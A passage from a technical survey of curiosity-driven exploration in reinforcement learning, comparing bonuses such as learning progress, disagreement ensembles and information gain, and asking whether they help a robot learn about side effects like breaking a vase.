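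An agent that can explain a breakage afterwards cannot necessarily predict it. In theory, the robot could estimate the chance of the vase breaking by sampling many values of z and checking how often it breaks, and with the best parameters the estimate would be right. However, Jarrett and colleagues note that their method does not guarantee sensible answers to counterfactual questions, because it only uses values of z inferred from what actually happened. An agent that wants to avoid side effects needs to answer such a question when a vase breaks, namely whether it would have survived a careful step.

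### Two networks to measure progress

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, returned to learning progress with a method called Learning Progress Monitoring, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It uses two networks. A dynamics model predicts the next observation, and an error model predicts how large the dynamics model's error was before its latest update. The bonus is

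predicted log error of the previous model − log error of the current model.

The agent stores its recent errors in a queue of fixed length, and both networks train at regular intervals. The bonus stays at zero until the queue is full. The model's average error on the lamp is the same before and after an update, so the lamp's average bonus is zero. A breakage that the model has just learned to predict gives a smaller error than before, so the agent earns a bonus for it. The error model averages over many outcomes, which makes the measurement less dependent on any single flicker.

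Hou and colleagues proved a link to information gain. Under their assumptions,

bonus ≥ information gain / c,

where c is a positive constant, and the bonus is zero exactly when the agent has learned nothing. They also showed that comparing the errors of two individual models, without the average, can give a negative bonus when the agent has in fact learned something.

Hou and colleagues describe the bonus as a monotone indicator of information gain, but the inequality only sets a minimum, which does not by itself imply that more information always brings a larger bonus. The proof also assumes Gaussian noise of the same size at every step, which doesn't hold in a corridor with one flickering lamp. They say that the case without this assumption is difficult to analyse, and rely on experiments instead.

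Those experiments are encouraging. In a 3D maze with 2,176 states, their agent visited the most states both when a wall showed static and when one action replaced the view with a random photograph. In a version of MountainCar, a simple control task, it covered 76.5% of the states without noise and 67.0% with an extra action that produced random observations. Curiosity with inverse-dynamics features, the older method, explored more without noise, but its coverage fell from 90.9% to 12.8% when the extra action was added.

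The logarithm could weaken the reward for learning about small side effects when other parts of the image are unpredictable, because it applies to the error averaged over the whole image. Suppose static fills 40% of the view with an error of 0.25 per pixel, which adds 0.10 to the average. A breaking vase fills 1% of the view with an error of 1, which adds 0.01. If the model learns to predict the breakage after an update, the average falls from 0.11 to 0.10, and the reward at the next breakage is ln(1.1) ≈ 0.10. If the rest of the view added only 0.0001 instead of 0.10, the reward for the same improvement would be ln(101) ≈ 4.6. The agent would ignore the static, as intended, but it would also lose most of its reward for learning about the vase.

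### A learned noise floor

*Curiosity-Critic* compares the current error with the lowest error the model will ever reach. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, wanted to reward an agent for improving its predictions about everything it has seen, including its earlier experience. Checking the whole history at every step would take too long. But if all the improvements count equally, they cancel when added up over training, much as the gains and losses on a bank account reduce to an opening and a closing balance. For each event the agent visits, what remains is

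error at the time of the visit − error of the final model.

The final model does not exist yet, so a second network, the critic, estimates its error. The critic learns from the world model's error on each event, measured just after the world model has trained on that event. Bhaskara and Wang argue that this is easier than learning to predict the event itself, because the critic only has to learn how hard the event is to predict.

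The method was tested on a 30 × 30 grid. Each cell in one half showed a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the test measured how well each agent's model predicted the fixed patterns.

| How the agent chose where to go | What it subtracted from prediction error | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Nothing | 7.11 |
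| One-step learning progress | Error on the same event after one update | 2.94 |
| Random moves | – | 2.35 |
| Curiosity-Critic | Critic's estimate of the final error | 1.86 |
| Known noise level | True noise level | 1.74 |

Raw prediction error left the agent stuck among the random patterns. One-step learning progress did much better but still worse than moving at random, which fits the finding that it keeps giving a small bonus for noise. The critic's estimate for the random half came within 5% of the true value after only 400 steps. The grid allows a clean comparison of bonuses, but Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested the method on games or robots.

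### A vase that breaks one time in a hundred

None of these experiments measured side effects, so we have to infer the cures' effect on them from the formulas. With a vase that always breaks, each cure leads to much the same result. The robot breaks a few vases while learning to predict the harm, and then the bonus fades. With a vase that breaks half the time, plain prediction error would give a lasting reward of 0.25 per step, which the cures remove.

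Rare, random harm is harder to learn about. Suppose an ordinary step has a 1% chance of breaking the vase. The chance that a robot takes 100 such steps without breaking it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. By then its model may predict an intact vase with no error, so bonuses computed from observed errors would be zero even though the robot has never seen the harm.

If the robot does see enough breakages to learn the odds, the average squared error settles at 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The cures correctly treat this error as noise, because more data would not make the next breakage more predictable. But the robot still needs to know that the risk exists. A model trained on squared error predicts the average outcome, which here is an image that is 99% intact vase and 1% broken vase. A planner using this image could easily miss the danger. A predicted variance would show that something about the vase is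 uncertain, but not what a bad outcome looks like.

Harm that only seems random is more worrying. Suppose one vase in a hundred has a hairline crack, and an ordinary step always breaks a cracked vase. The robot could learn to predict every breakage by looking for cracks. But until its model takes cracks into account, these breakages look exactly like random ones, and an estimate of the noise will include them. Bhaskara and Wang acknowledge that their critic's baseline also includes error that the model cannot reduce because of its limited capacity or training. They present this as an efficient use of a limited model, since the agent spends its time on what it can learn. But the agent may then have the least incentive to study the harms that its model has the most difficulty representing.

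The critic may correct underestimates of the noise more easily than overestimates. Bhaskara and Wang explain that if the critic underestimates the noise, the bonus stays high, so the agent returns and the extra data raises the estimate. By the same reasoning, if the critic overestimates the noise, the bonus is too low and the agent stays away. The critic then gets little data that could correct the estimate, so a robot could go on treating cracked vases as random events.

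## The alarm machine and knowledge of actions not taken

Whether a bonus helps the robot foresee a breakage depends on how much the robot can learn from the resulting experience about actions it did not try.

### Agents that seek only knowledge

Some theorists have studied this question with agents that have no task reward. *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines an agent called KL-KSA, which starts with a list of possible environments and a probability for each. It updates these probabilities after every observation, and its reward is the information gain.

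A related agent seeks surprise. Its reward for an observation e is −log ξ(e), where

ξ(e) = Σ over environments of (probability of the environment) × (probability of e in that environment).

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, point out that ξ(e) can fall below 1 because of either reducible or irreducible uncertainty. If every environment on the list is deterministic, all the uncertainty is reducible, so an agent that seeks surprise also seeks knowledge. Once the list includes random environments, the rewards for surprise and knowledge differ. The flickering lamp gives one bit of surprise but no information. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that such noise distracts the surprise-seeking agent from telling environments apart.

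Orseau and his co-authors showed that KL-KSA does not treat noise as information. They also showed that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, which is close to what foresight requires, and that it avoids actions leading to inescapable traps. Avoiding traps protects the vase less, because a robot that has broken a vase can still learn about everything else. Aslanides and colleagues stress that such agents are models of rational behaviour, not practical algorithms.

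### When one record can replace another

Viteri and colleagues note that the 2013 prediction result covers only what could still happen from the agent's present situation. To count missed opportunities as well, they rank policies by how well experience from one can substitute for experience from another, with both starting from the beginning.

A "world" here is one complete account of how the environment responds to actions. Policy A ranks at least as high as policy B if a fixed procedure, called a decoder, can turn A's record of actions and observations into a convincing record for B. The decoder may use random numbers, and A may collect data for longer than B, but the decoder must work in every possible world without knowing which one is real. A strictly dominates B if A's record can replace B's but not the reverse.

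Suppose the corridor could be in either of two worlds. An ordinary step breaks the vase in one world but not in the other, and a careful step is safe in both. A robot that takes the ordinary step learns which world it is in, and a decoder can easily use that to reconstruct the careful robot's record. A robot that takes only careful steps sees an intact vase in both worlds, so its decoder can't determine what an ordinary step would have done. The policy that may break the vase therefore dominates the policy that spares it.

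### The alarm machine

The main example in "When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?" is a machine with an alarm that rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. The agent's first action fixes the machine's mode for good:

- If the agent inspects, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then goes blank.
- If the agent plays, it gets a random code instead, and the display stays on. The agent can set a digit on it by pressing one of two buttons, and a coin flip sets the colour.

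The agent already knows how the display works, so it learns nothing from watching it. Every second observation after the first comes from the alarm, which the agent can hear in both modes.

A decoder can reconstruct the record of an agent that played from the record of one that inspected, by generating the display's output from the known rule and copying the alarm observations. It cannot recover the answer that inspecting gives from the record of an agent that played, because the alarm may still ring later, however long it has been silent.

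Viteri and colleagues measure a decoder's error by the total variation distance between its output and the real record, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any set of outcomes. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The researchers score each decoder by its error in the world where it does worst, then take the decoder with the lowest score.

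Suppose the agent inspects with probability s. A simple decoder copies the answer if the agent has it and otherwise tosses a coin. Without an inspection, the decoder is wrong half the time, so its error is (1 − s)/2 in every world.

No decoder can do better. Pick any time t, and compare the world where the alarm never rings with one where it rings after t. If the agent played, its record up to t looks the same in both worlds, so the two distributions of records are only s apart. The answers from an inspection are always different, so they are 1 apart. If a decoder has an error of at most ε in each world, the distances must satisfy

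1 ≤ ε + s + ε, so ε ≥ (1 − s)/2.

Collecting data for longer does not help, because there is always a world with a later alarm. An agent that never inspects cannot get its error below 1/2, the same as tossing a coin.

### Agents that skip the inspection

An agent that maximises surprise never inspects, for any discount factor between 0 and 1. Its first observation gives two bits of surprise on average, whether it inspects or plays. After an inspection, one bit comes from the answer and the other from a random colour, while after playing, both bits are noise. From then on, a live display adds one bit every other step and a blank display adds nothing.

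A count-based bonus also leads the agent to skip the inspection. Viteri and colleagues used a bonus of 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the agent has already seen the observation. After an inspection, almost every observation is the same, so the bonus shrinks quickly. By their bounds, an agent that inspects can collect a total bonus of at most about 65 over 1,000 steps, while one that keeps pressing the right button collects at least 85. They proved that every best policy skips the inspection if the agent adds up its bonus over 64 steps or more. With no time limit, the total is infinite for every policy, so the bonus no longer favours either choice.

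Empowerment rewards an agent for being able to influence its later observations. In this machine, empowerment is one bit when the observation comes from a live display and zero otherwise. After the first step, it averages (1 − s)/2 bits per step, which is also the expression for the error. An agent that raises this reward by inspecting less therefore raises its error by the same amount.

Similar failures occur outside the alarm example. In a three-state environment, Viteri and colleagues studied an agent that tries to spread its time evenly over states. Its best policy is to always move to a random state, so it never takes another action that would reveal how the environment works.

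### Agents that inspect, and why patience matters

Rewarding information gain leads to the opposite choice. So does rewarding Brier gain, which is the sum of the squared changes in the agent's probabilities for the different worlds. Viteri and colleagues gave the agent a probability of 1/2 that the alarm never rings, 1/4 that it rings at the first opportunity, 1/8 at the second, and so on. Agents that maximise either reward always inspect if they have a fixed number of steps or discount later rewards by any amount.

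Without discounting or a time limit, though, every policy earns the same total reward, two bits of information or 2/3 in Brier gain, whether or not it inspects. The agent eventually either hears the alarm or is gradually convinced by the silence that it won't ring. After ten silent opportunities, the probability that the alarm will still ring is only 1/1,025. On average the agent then knows almost everything, but if the alarm is going to ring later, the agent is confidently wrong.

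This indifference matters if the alarm stands for a delayed side effect, such as a leak that starts long after the robot bumps a pipe. A perfectly patient agent gains as much information by waiting for the leak as by finding out about it in advance. Discounting makes knowledge more valuable the sooner it comes, but gives no extra value to knowing in time to prevent the leak.

Even a reward for changing an agent's beliefs can favour learning less. Viteri and colleagues constructed a second environment with sixteen equally likely worlds, each described by four bits. The agent can start with an action that reveals all four bits at once, or with one that reveals three of them one at a time and makes the fourth impossible to learn. The table gives the total reward without discounting.

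| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier gain | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger change | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute change | 1.88 | 3 |

The last two rewards come from the 2013 work on knowledge-seeking agents. Absolute change adds up how much each probability changes, and Hellinger change adds up the squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities. Each yes-or-no answer with even odds moves half of the total probability from the worlds it rules out to the rest, which gives an absolute change of 1, so three such answers give 3. Learning everything at once moves 15/16 of the probability to the true world, which gives only 15/8. Agents with either reward therefore choose the three bits if γ is at least 0.9, and have to guess the fourth. Yet both rewards lead agents to inspect in the alarm machine, so success in one environment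 does not guarantee success in another.

### From finitely many worlds to infinitely many

Viteri and colleagues proved that if there are finitely many worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero probability, a policy that strictly dominates another always earns a higher undiscounted total reward, whether the reward is information gain or Brier gain. This is because the average error limits the error in each world. If the least likely world has probability a, a decoder with an average error of ε has an error of at most ε/a in any world, so the worst error goes to zero as the average does.

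The alarm machine has infinitely many worlds with ever smaller probabilities, so no single positive a works for all of them. Viteri and colleagues extended the guarantee to some infinite sets of worlds under further conditions. Even with finitely many worlds, a may be tiny. If a dangerous world has a probability of one in a thousand, the error in that world can be 0.1 even when the average error is only 0.0001.

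The guarantee also holds only without discounting. With γ = 0.5, three bits gained two steps later count for only 0.75, less than one bit gained now. An agent that discounts this heavily could therefore choose the single bit even if the slower policy would have revealed that bit too.

Sometimes no policy can learn everything. Suppose an agent's first action can read only one of two unknown bits. If it reads bit 1 with probability s and bit 2 otherwise, its error is (1 − s)/2 for bit 1 and s/2 for bit 2, so at least one error is 1/4 or more. Irreversible side effects can create the same problem. For example, a robot that has broken its only vase with one kind of step cannot test whether another kind would have broken it too.

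Viteri and colleagues also constructed a score that rewards every strict improvement, even when there are infinitely many worlds. The score subtracts a weighted sum of the errors in replacing other policies' experience. But they proved that, in general, no algorithm can compute such a score for every policy a computer could follow.

### A test on 22 sets of worlds

A practical comparison used small versions of this score on 22 sets of four or eight worlds. An agent had three steps, with two possible actions and observations at each. One version minimised the average error over all 128 three-step plans, and the other minimised the largest error. The test was then to replace the record of the hardest of 32,768 four-step plans.

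The policies with the lowest average error did better on this test than those with the highest Brier gain in 18 of the 22 sets, tied in two and did worse in two. A further experiment started from one of the lowest-average-error policies in each set and minimised the largest error while keeping the Brier gain at least as high. The new policy did better than the original in 15 sets and worse in six, so the way the errors are combined matters too.

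Viteri and colleagues also gave each method up to five steps and checked whether its policy could replace six fixed three-step records, one from each method, with an error of at most 0.02.

| What the agent maximised or minimised | Sets passed after four steps | Sets passed after five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 4 | 16 |
| Average error | 4 | 14 |
| Brier gain | 6 | 10 |
| Information gain | 5 | 8 |
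| Count-based bonus | 3 | 5 |
| Nothing (random actions) | 1 | 4 |

After five steps, counting did little better than acting at random, which fits its failure in the alarm machine. But Viteri and colleagues designed these comparisons after looking at the cases, and they do not claim that their scores are better in general. In an earlier benchmark on ten sets of worlds, a related score tied with Brier gain on five sets and lost to it on the other five.

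The experiments used a planner that knew how every possible world would respond, not a trained network, and the proofs concern agents that maximise their reward exactly. A trained network has to estimate its uncertainty and may never find the best policy. It could also learn more than the proofs suggest, because a surprise-seeking network would probably inspect the machine a few times during training before it settled on the display, and those early records would contain the answer.

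### What the ranking leaves out

For a robot that must learn what an ordinary step does, the proofs rank information gain above surprise and counting. But the ranking is based only on the records the agent obtains, not on what it destroys to obtain them. Inspecting the machine leaves the agent without a working display, but neither that loss nor a broken vase would change the ranking.

Suppose a label in the corridor states whether the vase is fragile. Reading it gives the robot the same one bit of information as taking an ordinary step into position 5. If the label is at position 2, a robot that maximises discounted information gain reads it first and has no further reason to test the vase. If the label is at position 7, the robot takes the ordinary step into position 5, because that gives it the bit two steps sooner. The bonus rewards the robot for getting the information, but whether it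 uses a safe or a harmful source depends on where the label is.

Agents that explore thoroughly enough may run into every kind of harm. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents that, in any computable environment, eventually do as well as their situation still allows. They proved that if permanent near-maximal reward is never available, such an agent will, with probability 1, make every event either happen or become permanently inaccessible. The event could be a vase breaking or the agent being destroyed.

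The result covers Inq, an agent that explores like KL-KSA, and more often when it expects to gain more information. Cohen and colleagues proposed an alternative agent that hands control to a mentor instead of exploring itself, and does so more often when it expects to gain more information. They proved that its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that its probability of asking for help falls to zero. The mentor decides which risks are worth taking, so the agent's safety depends on the mentor's judgement.

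## Plan2Explore and exploring before the task is known

Most of the practical bonuses described so far are calculated after the agent acts, which is too late to guide a plan. The corridor robot takes a step, compares the result with its prediction, and gets its bonus after the vase has broken. A robot with a good enough world model could predict which actions would teach it the most before taking them. It could even do this before its designers have chosen a task for it, which is called task-agnostic exploration. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) introduced Plan2Explore, an agent that does both.

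### Five predictions of the next image

Plan2Explore's only observations are camera images of 64 × 64 pixels. An encoder turns each image into 1,024 features, and the world model combines these with its memory of earlier images and actions to form a latent state, a compact summary of the situation. One part of the model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. The decoder reconstructs the image from the latent state, so a vase in view affects the training loss, as in the Dreamer family.

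Alongside the world model, Sekar and colleagues trained five small networks. Each one takes the latent state and an action and predicts the features of the next image. The five start from different random weights and see the data in different orders, so they tend to disagree where data is scarce. The bonus is the variance of their predictions, which for a single feature is

D(s, a) = (1/4) × Σ over the five networks of (μ_k − μ′)²,

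where μ_k is the prediction of network k and μ′ is the average of the five.

Suppose one feature is 0 for an intact vase and 1 for a broken one, and the robot has never taken an ordinary step into position 5. If the five networks predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the bonus for that step is 0.1. After enough breakages, the networks all predict 1 and the bonus is zero. They all come to predict 0.5 for the flickering lamp, so that bonus fades too, although every prediction is still wrong by 0.5.

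The formula doesn't need the next observation, so the agent can calculate the bonus for actions it has only imagined. Plan2Explore trains its exploration policy only on imagined paths, using the Dreamer agent's learning method. It starts from latent states in its memory, runs the world model forward, adds up the disagreement along each path, and adjusts the policy to increase the total. The policy then acts in the real environment, the new data improves the world model and the five networks, and the cycle repeats. So a robot at position 1 can head for the vase because it expects to learn something there.

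When exploration ends, the designers supply a reward function. The agent labels its stored experience with rewards, trains a network to predict reward from the latent state, and learns a policy for the task from trajectories simulated by its world model. The designers could add a penalty for broken vases at this stage, but the network learns to predict that penalty from the stored experience, which therefore needs to include some broken vases.

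### From information gain to disagreement

Sekar and colleagues derived their bonus from information gain. Let w stand for the unknown parameters of the environment's dynamics and h′ for the next image's features. The expected information gain from taking action a in state s is

I(h′; w | s, a) = H(h′ | s, a) − H(h′ | w, s, a).

The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about what it will see next. The second is noise, the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew w. The difference is the uncertainty the agent can reduce by learning w.

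Plan2Explore approximates the agent's beliefs about w with its five networks, treating each as equally likely to be right. It assumes that every network predicts a Gaussian distribution with its own mean but the same fixed variance σ². The entropy of a Gaussian depends only on its variance, so the second term is constant, and maximising information gain means maximising the first term, the entropy of a mixture of five Gaussians. That entropy has no simple formula, but it grows as the five means move apart, so Sekar and colleagues used the variance of the means instead.

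We can check how close this substitute is. For one feature, let V be the average squared distance of the five means from their own average. The mixture then has variance σ² + V, and no distribution with that variance has more entropy than a Gaussian, so

information gain ≤ ½ ln(1 + V/σ²).

When V is small compared with σ², the information gain is close to V/(2σ²), and the bonus is a good substitute for it. When V is large, the bonus is a poor substitute, because the variance has no limit but the agent can learn at most which of its five networks is right, which is log₂ 5 or about 2.3 bits. A vase that shatters across the whole view can therefore earn a much larger bonus than a hairline crack, even if the agent would learn the same thing from either.

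Because its variance is fixed, Plan2Explore also gives the same disagreement the same bonus in noisy and quiet places, even though it carries less information in a noisy one. Sekar and colleagues note that if the noise varies, their method measures information about the average outcome. Caron and colleagues let each network predict its own variance. They then estimate information gain by subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of their mixture. In a small regression test, total uncertainty rose sharply in a noisy region with plenty of data, while the estimated information gain stayed low.

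For the lamp, the fixed variance matters little. If each network trains on its own random resample of n flickers, their disagreement is about 0.25/n, so the total bonus over a thousand flickers is less than 2, compared with 250 for plain prediction error.

A more serious problem is that the networks can all agree on a wrong prediction. If all five were trained only on data in which vases survive, they may all predict that the next vase will survive an ordinary step. The robot then gets no bonus for finding out and no warning that the vase might break. Different starting weights make this less likely but do not rule it out.

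### The cheetah that learned only to run forward

Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies such as a pendulum, a walker and a cheetah. They ran each experiment with three random seeds. As a reference, they used Dreamer, which received the task reward throughout. The other four baselines explored without a task reward: an agent with a prediction-error bonus, an older ensemble method called MAX, an agent that acted randomly, and a version of Plan2Explore that could not plan more than one step beyond its stored experience. All of them used the same world model.

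| Agent | Average score on 20 tasks, no practice | Average score on 8 tasks, short practice |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer, with task reward | 695 | 700 |
| Plan2Explore | 564 | 644 |
| Prediction error | 489 | 538 |
| Plan2Explore, one step ahead | – | 259 |
| MAX | – | 210 |
| Random actions | 342 | 155 |

For the first column, the agents explored for 3.5 million steps and then learned each task purely in imagination. For the second, they explored for a million steps and practised the task for 150,000. Planning further ahead helped, but the averages include some failures. Without practice, Plan2Explore scored 183 at making a four-legged robot walk, compared with 921 for Dreamer, and random actions beat it on all three tasks with a robotic finger.

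The experiment most relevant to side effects used the cheetah. One Dreamer agent collected data only while learning to run forward. Sekar and colleagues then gave it rewards for running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward. It had to learn these tasks inside its existing world model, without collecting new data. It could run forward well, but on the new tasks it did about as badly as an agent whose data came from random actions. Plan2Explore had explored without any task reward. Its model supported all four tasks, and it beat Dreamer on the three new ones.

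Both agents learn by reconstructing images. Dreamer's decoder could have learned to reconstruct a cheetah mid-flip, but an agent that runs forward collects few such images. The result therefore shows the effect of the data rather than the training loss. The losses do differ slightly, because Dreamer's model also learns to predict the task reward, which could bias its latent states towards representing forward speed.

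Training a model to predict observations therefore does not, on its own, guarantee that a robot will model its vase. A robot that has settled on careful steps is in a similar position to the forward-running cheetah, and has no images of breakage to learn from. If it has settled on ordinary steps instead, it could learn to predict breakages without a bonus. Exploration mainly teaches the agent about harms off its usual path, which become important when its task or surroundings change.

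The experiment used one simulated body, changed the reward but not the environment, and measured only the agent's performance. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) proposes a harder test, in which an agent explores without reward and then faces challenges in a modified environment.

### A guarantee for every reward

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) proved in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can explore without seeing any reward, then use the same data to find a near-optimal policy for any reward function it is given. Near-optimal means that the policy's expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. Their environment has S states and A actions, each episode lasts H steps, and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1.

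Their algorithm has four steps:

1. For each state and each step of the episode, create an artificial reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, and use a standard learning algorithm to find policies that get there.
2. Repeatedly pick one of these policies at random, run it and record what happens.
3. Estimate the probability of each transition by counting.
4. When a reward function arrives, plan with the estimated probabilities.

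With probability at least 1 − p, this works for any number of reward functions after at most

c × [H⁵S²Aι/ε² + H⁷S⁴Aι³/ε]

episodes, where c is a constant and ι = log(SAH/(pε)). The reward functions may even depend on the data.

"Any reward" includes one that is lower for a delivery if the robot has broken the vase. The designers can think of this penalty after the robot has finished exploring, but the states must distinguish a broken vase from an intact one. The eight-state description of the corridor leaves out the vase, so no reward function over those states could penalize breaking it.

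The guarantee also allows the agent to neglect states that it can hardly ever reach. Jin and colleagues call a state significant if some policy reaches it with probability at least δ, and they set δ = ε/(2SH²). For the corridor with 16 states, ten steps and ε = 0.1, this is about one in 32,000. Neglecting rarer events is harmless when no step can lose more than 1 unit of reward. But if the designers later want to avoid a disaster 1,000 times worse than a failed delivery, they have to shrink all the rewards, and ε with them, by a factor of 1,000 to fit it on the same scale, which makes the main term of the bound a million times larger.

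### What the extra coverage costs

Jin and colleagues also proved that any algorithm with this guarantee needs on the order of S²AH²/ε² episodes in the worst case. A single reward known in advance requires about SAH²/ε², so preparing for every reward takes about S times as many episodes. Their lower bound had a smaller power of H than the known upper bounds. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) closed this gap for environments whose dynamics may change from one step to the next. The table gives the leading terms for that case, without constants and logarithms.

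| What the agent must prepare for | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| One known reward | SAH³/ε² |
| Any reward from a modest list drawn up in advance | SAH³/ε² |
| Any reward at all | S²AH³/ε² |

The extra factor arises because an agent preparing for arbitrary rewards must learn the probability of each state an action could lead to, and there can be up to S such states. With one reward, it would only need to learn how good each action's outcome is on average.

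The number of states grows quickly with the number of things the robot could break. With one vase the corridor has 16 states, and with ten separate vases it has 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192. Designers can avoid the extra factor of S if they can list the possible penalties in advance, but a curiosity bonus is most attractive for the harms that nobody listed.

Exploring this way breaks vases as well as taking time. In the first step of the algorithm, the robot trains policies to reach each state, including "position 5, vase broken". Jin and colleagues proved that the resulting data covers every significant state and action to within a factor of 2SAH of the best any policy could do. With 16 states, 3 actions and 10 steps in the corridor, that factor is 2 × 16 × 3 × 10 = 960. The robot could reach the broken-vase state with certainty on its fifth step, so on average the data must include each action in that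 state at least once every 960 runs. Since there are three actions, at least one run in 320 must pass through the state. The theorem also assumes that every run starts afresh, so a broken vase must be replaced before the next run.

A novelty bonus can provide similar coverage, but less efficiently. Jin and colleagues analysed a variant of the older algorithm R-max that rewards the agent only for reaching states it has not yet visited often enough. According to Ridel and Cohen, its sample complexity is on the order of H¹¹S²A/ε³.

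### Exploring only for the reward

An agent can also explore only what matters for its task reward. *Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) starts from posterior sampling, a standard exploration method that uses no bonus. The agent keeps a probability for each environment it might be in. For each episode, it samples one environment according to these probabilities, follows the best policy for that environment, and then updates the probabilities.

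Posterior sampling can waste effort. Suppose an agent acts in N environments at once, each action affects all of them, and rewards in environment n are at most 1/n. An agent that uses posterior sampling keeps trying to identify all N environments, even though the later ones offer almost no reward.

Their alternative, value-equivalent sampling, simplifies the environment before each episode. If M is the real environment, the agent looks for a model M̃ that

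minimises I(M; M̃), provided that the average of d(M, M̃) is at most D.

Here I(M; M̃) is how much information the model contains about the environment, d measures the error in the model's values, and D is the error that the designers will tolerate. In one version, d is the largest squared error in the optimal value of any state and action. The agent draws an environment as before, simplifies it, and follows the best policy for the simplified version.

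If the delivery reward is the only reward, a model in which vases never break qualifies even with D = 0. The agent may still break a vase by chance, but it will not deliberately test what happens.

Even a penalty may not change this. Suppose the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.1, and the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that an ordinary step breaks it. A model in which the vase never breaks is wrong by 0.1 half the time, so its average squared error is 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005. If D is 0.005 or more, the robot can use this model and ignore the penalty. If D is 0.0025, it can use a model in which the vase breaks half the time, which is wrong by 0.05 either way. This model also contains no information about whether an ordinary step breaks the vase, but it makes the careful step look better. The robot then avoids breaking the vase without finding out whether an ordinary step would have broken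 it.

Arumugam and Van Roy bound the total reward that the agent loses over K episodes by

√(Γ K R(D)) + 2K(H + 1)√D,

where R(D) is the smallest amount of information that meets the tolerance at the start and Γ limits the squared loss per unit of information learned. The first term is the cost of learning and the second is the cost of using a simplified model. They assume that a finite Γ exists and leave the proof to future work. With D = 0, the information needed grows with S²A if the model must give correct values for every policy, but only with SAH if it must give correct optimal values. Here too, serving a wider range of purposes costs an extra factor of S, apart from the dependence on H.

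Designers can instead limit how much information the agent can hold and look for the best model within that limit. Details that do not affect the task reward, such as the vase, then use up capacity without improving the model. Arumugam and Van Roy left open how to apply their method to complex inputs such as images. *Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later combined the method with deep learning, and its agent found optimal solutions more efficiently than a version that always aimed for the optimum.

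### Which kind a capable optimiser would use

If an agent has a single fixed reward, exploring only for that reward seems better because it takes less exploration, and the difference grows with the size of the environment. *Exploration Unbound* (2024) considers environments so complex that an agent can never finish exploring them, and argues that deciding what to learn is probably a critical ability there. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that write machine-learning programs. Their model predicts only the reward a program would earn if the agent ran it. The model would not need to predict that a program would also fill a shared disk, unless filling the disk changed the reward.

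*General agents contain world models* (2025) proved that any agent that does well enough on a diverse enough set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The paper gives an algorithm for extracting this model from the agent's policy. The model must become more accurate as the agent improves or its goals become more complex. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extended the result to agents that choose actions at random and to less general agents.

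These results are compatible because what an agent has to model depends on its goals. Under value equivalence, a robot with a hundred delivery routes could still leave the vase out of its model, but a household robot that may have to dust, move or pack the vase would have to include it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise argues that a model only needs to capture the properties relevant to its purpose.

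A capable optimiser would therefore probably explore as widely as its expected rewards justify. Broad exploration can help even when there is only one task. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) collected data with Plan2Explore and found that this data covered a wider range of states than data from agents pursuing a task. Adding it helped agents trained on fixed datasets cope with unfamiliar states. But the optimiser would stop exploring when further knowledge no longer improved its expected reward, so it would have no reason to learn about a side effect that never affects any reward.

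### Exploration for robots in 2025 and 2026

Disagreement remains a common exploration bonus. *InDRiVE* (2025) uses it to train a world model for driving before the agent receives a task. A new model is likely to predict collisions badly, so this bonus may lead the agent towards them. *PROWL* (2026) trains a policy specifically to expose a world model's failures, so that the model can learn from them.

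This kind of exploration is harder to justify on physical robots. *PlayWorld* (2026) describes reducing the model's uncertainty as an ideal way to collect data, but warns that the bonus can be unstable and can drift, complicating monitoring and safety. Instead, its robots play with objects in varied ways while staying close to movements their existing policy would make. This probably limits the damage they do, but also how much they learn about causing damage. ActSafe (2024) keeps the disagreement bonus but adds a safety limit.

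Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to See through Action*, found a more direct link between curiosity and force. They trained simulated robot arms to collect images, with one bonus for images that were hard to reconstruct and another for movements whose results were hard to predict. The second bonus biases the robot towards large movements, which change the image more and so tend to produce larger prediction errors. They corrected for this by comparing each error with the error expected for that situation and action. Adding the uncorrected movement bonus made the robot's reconstruction error 6.8% lower than with the image bonus alone, and adding the corrected one made it 14.5% lower. The correction might also make the robot gentler in a room full of vases, but their main experiment had no objects in the scene.

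A model must be able to tell similar actions apart to distinguish an ordinary step from a careful one. *World Action Verifier* (2026) started with a model trained on 200 transitions and added 100 in each of three rounds. Choosing transitions by the model's uncertainty worked poorly early on, and choosing by learning progress wasted data on what the model already predicted well. The paper's own method chooses transitions where the world model and a separate video model disagree. It selected more of the rare moments when the agent interacts with something, and the resulting model better preserved the differences between actions.

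### Models that keep only what the task needs

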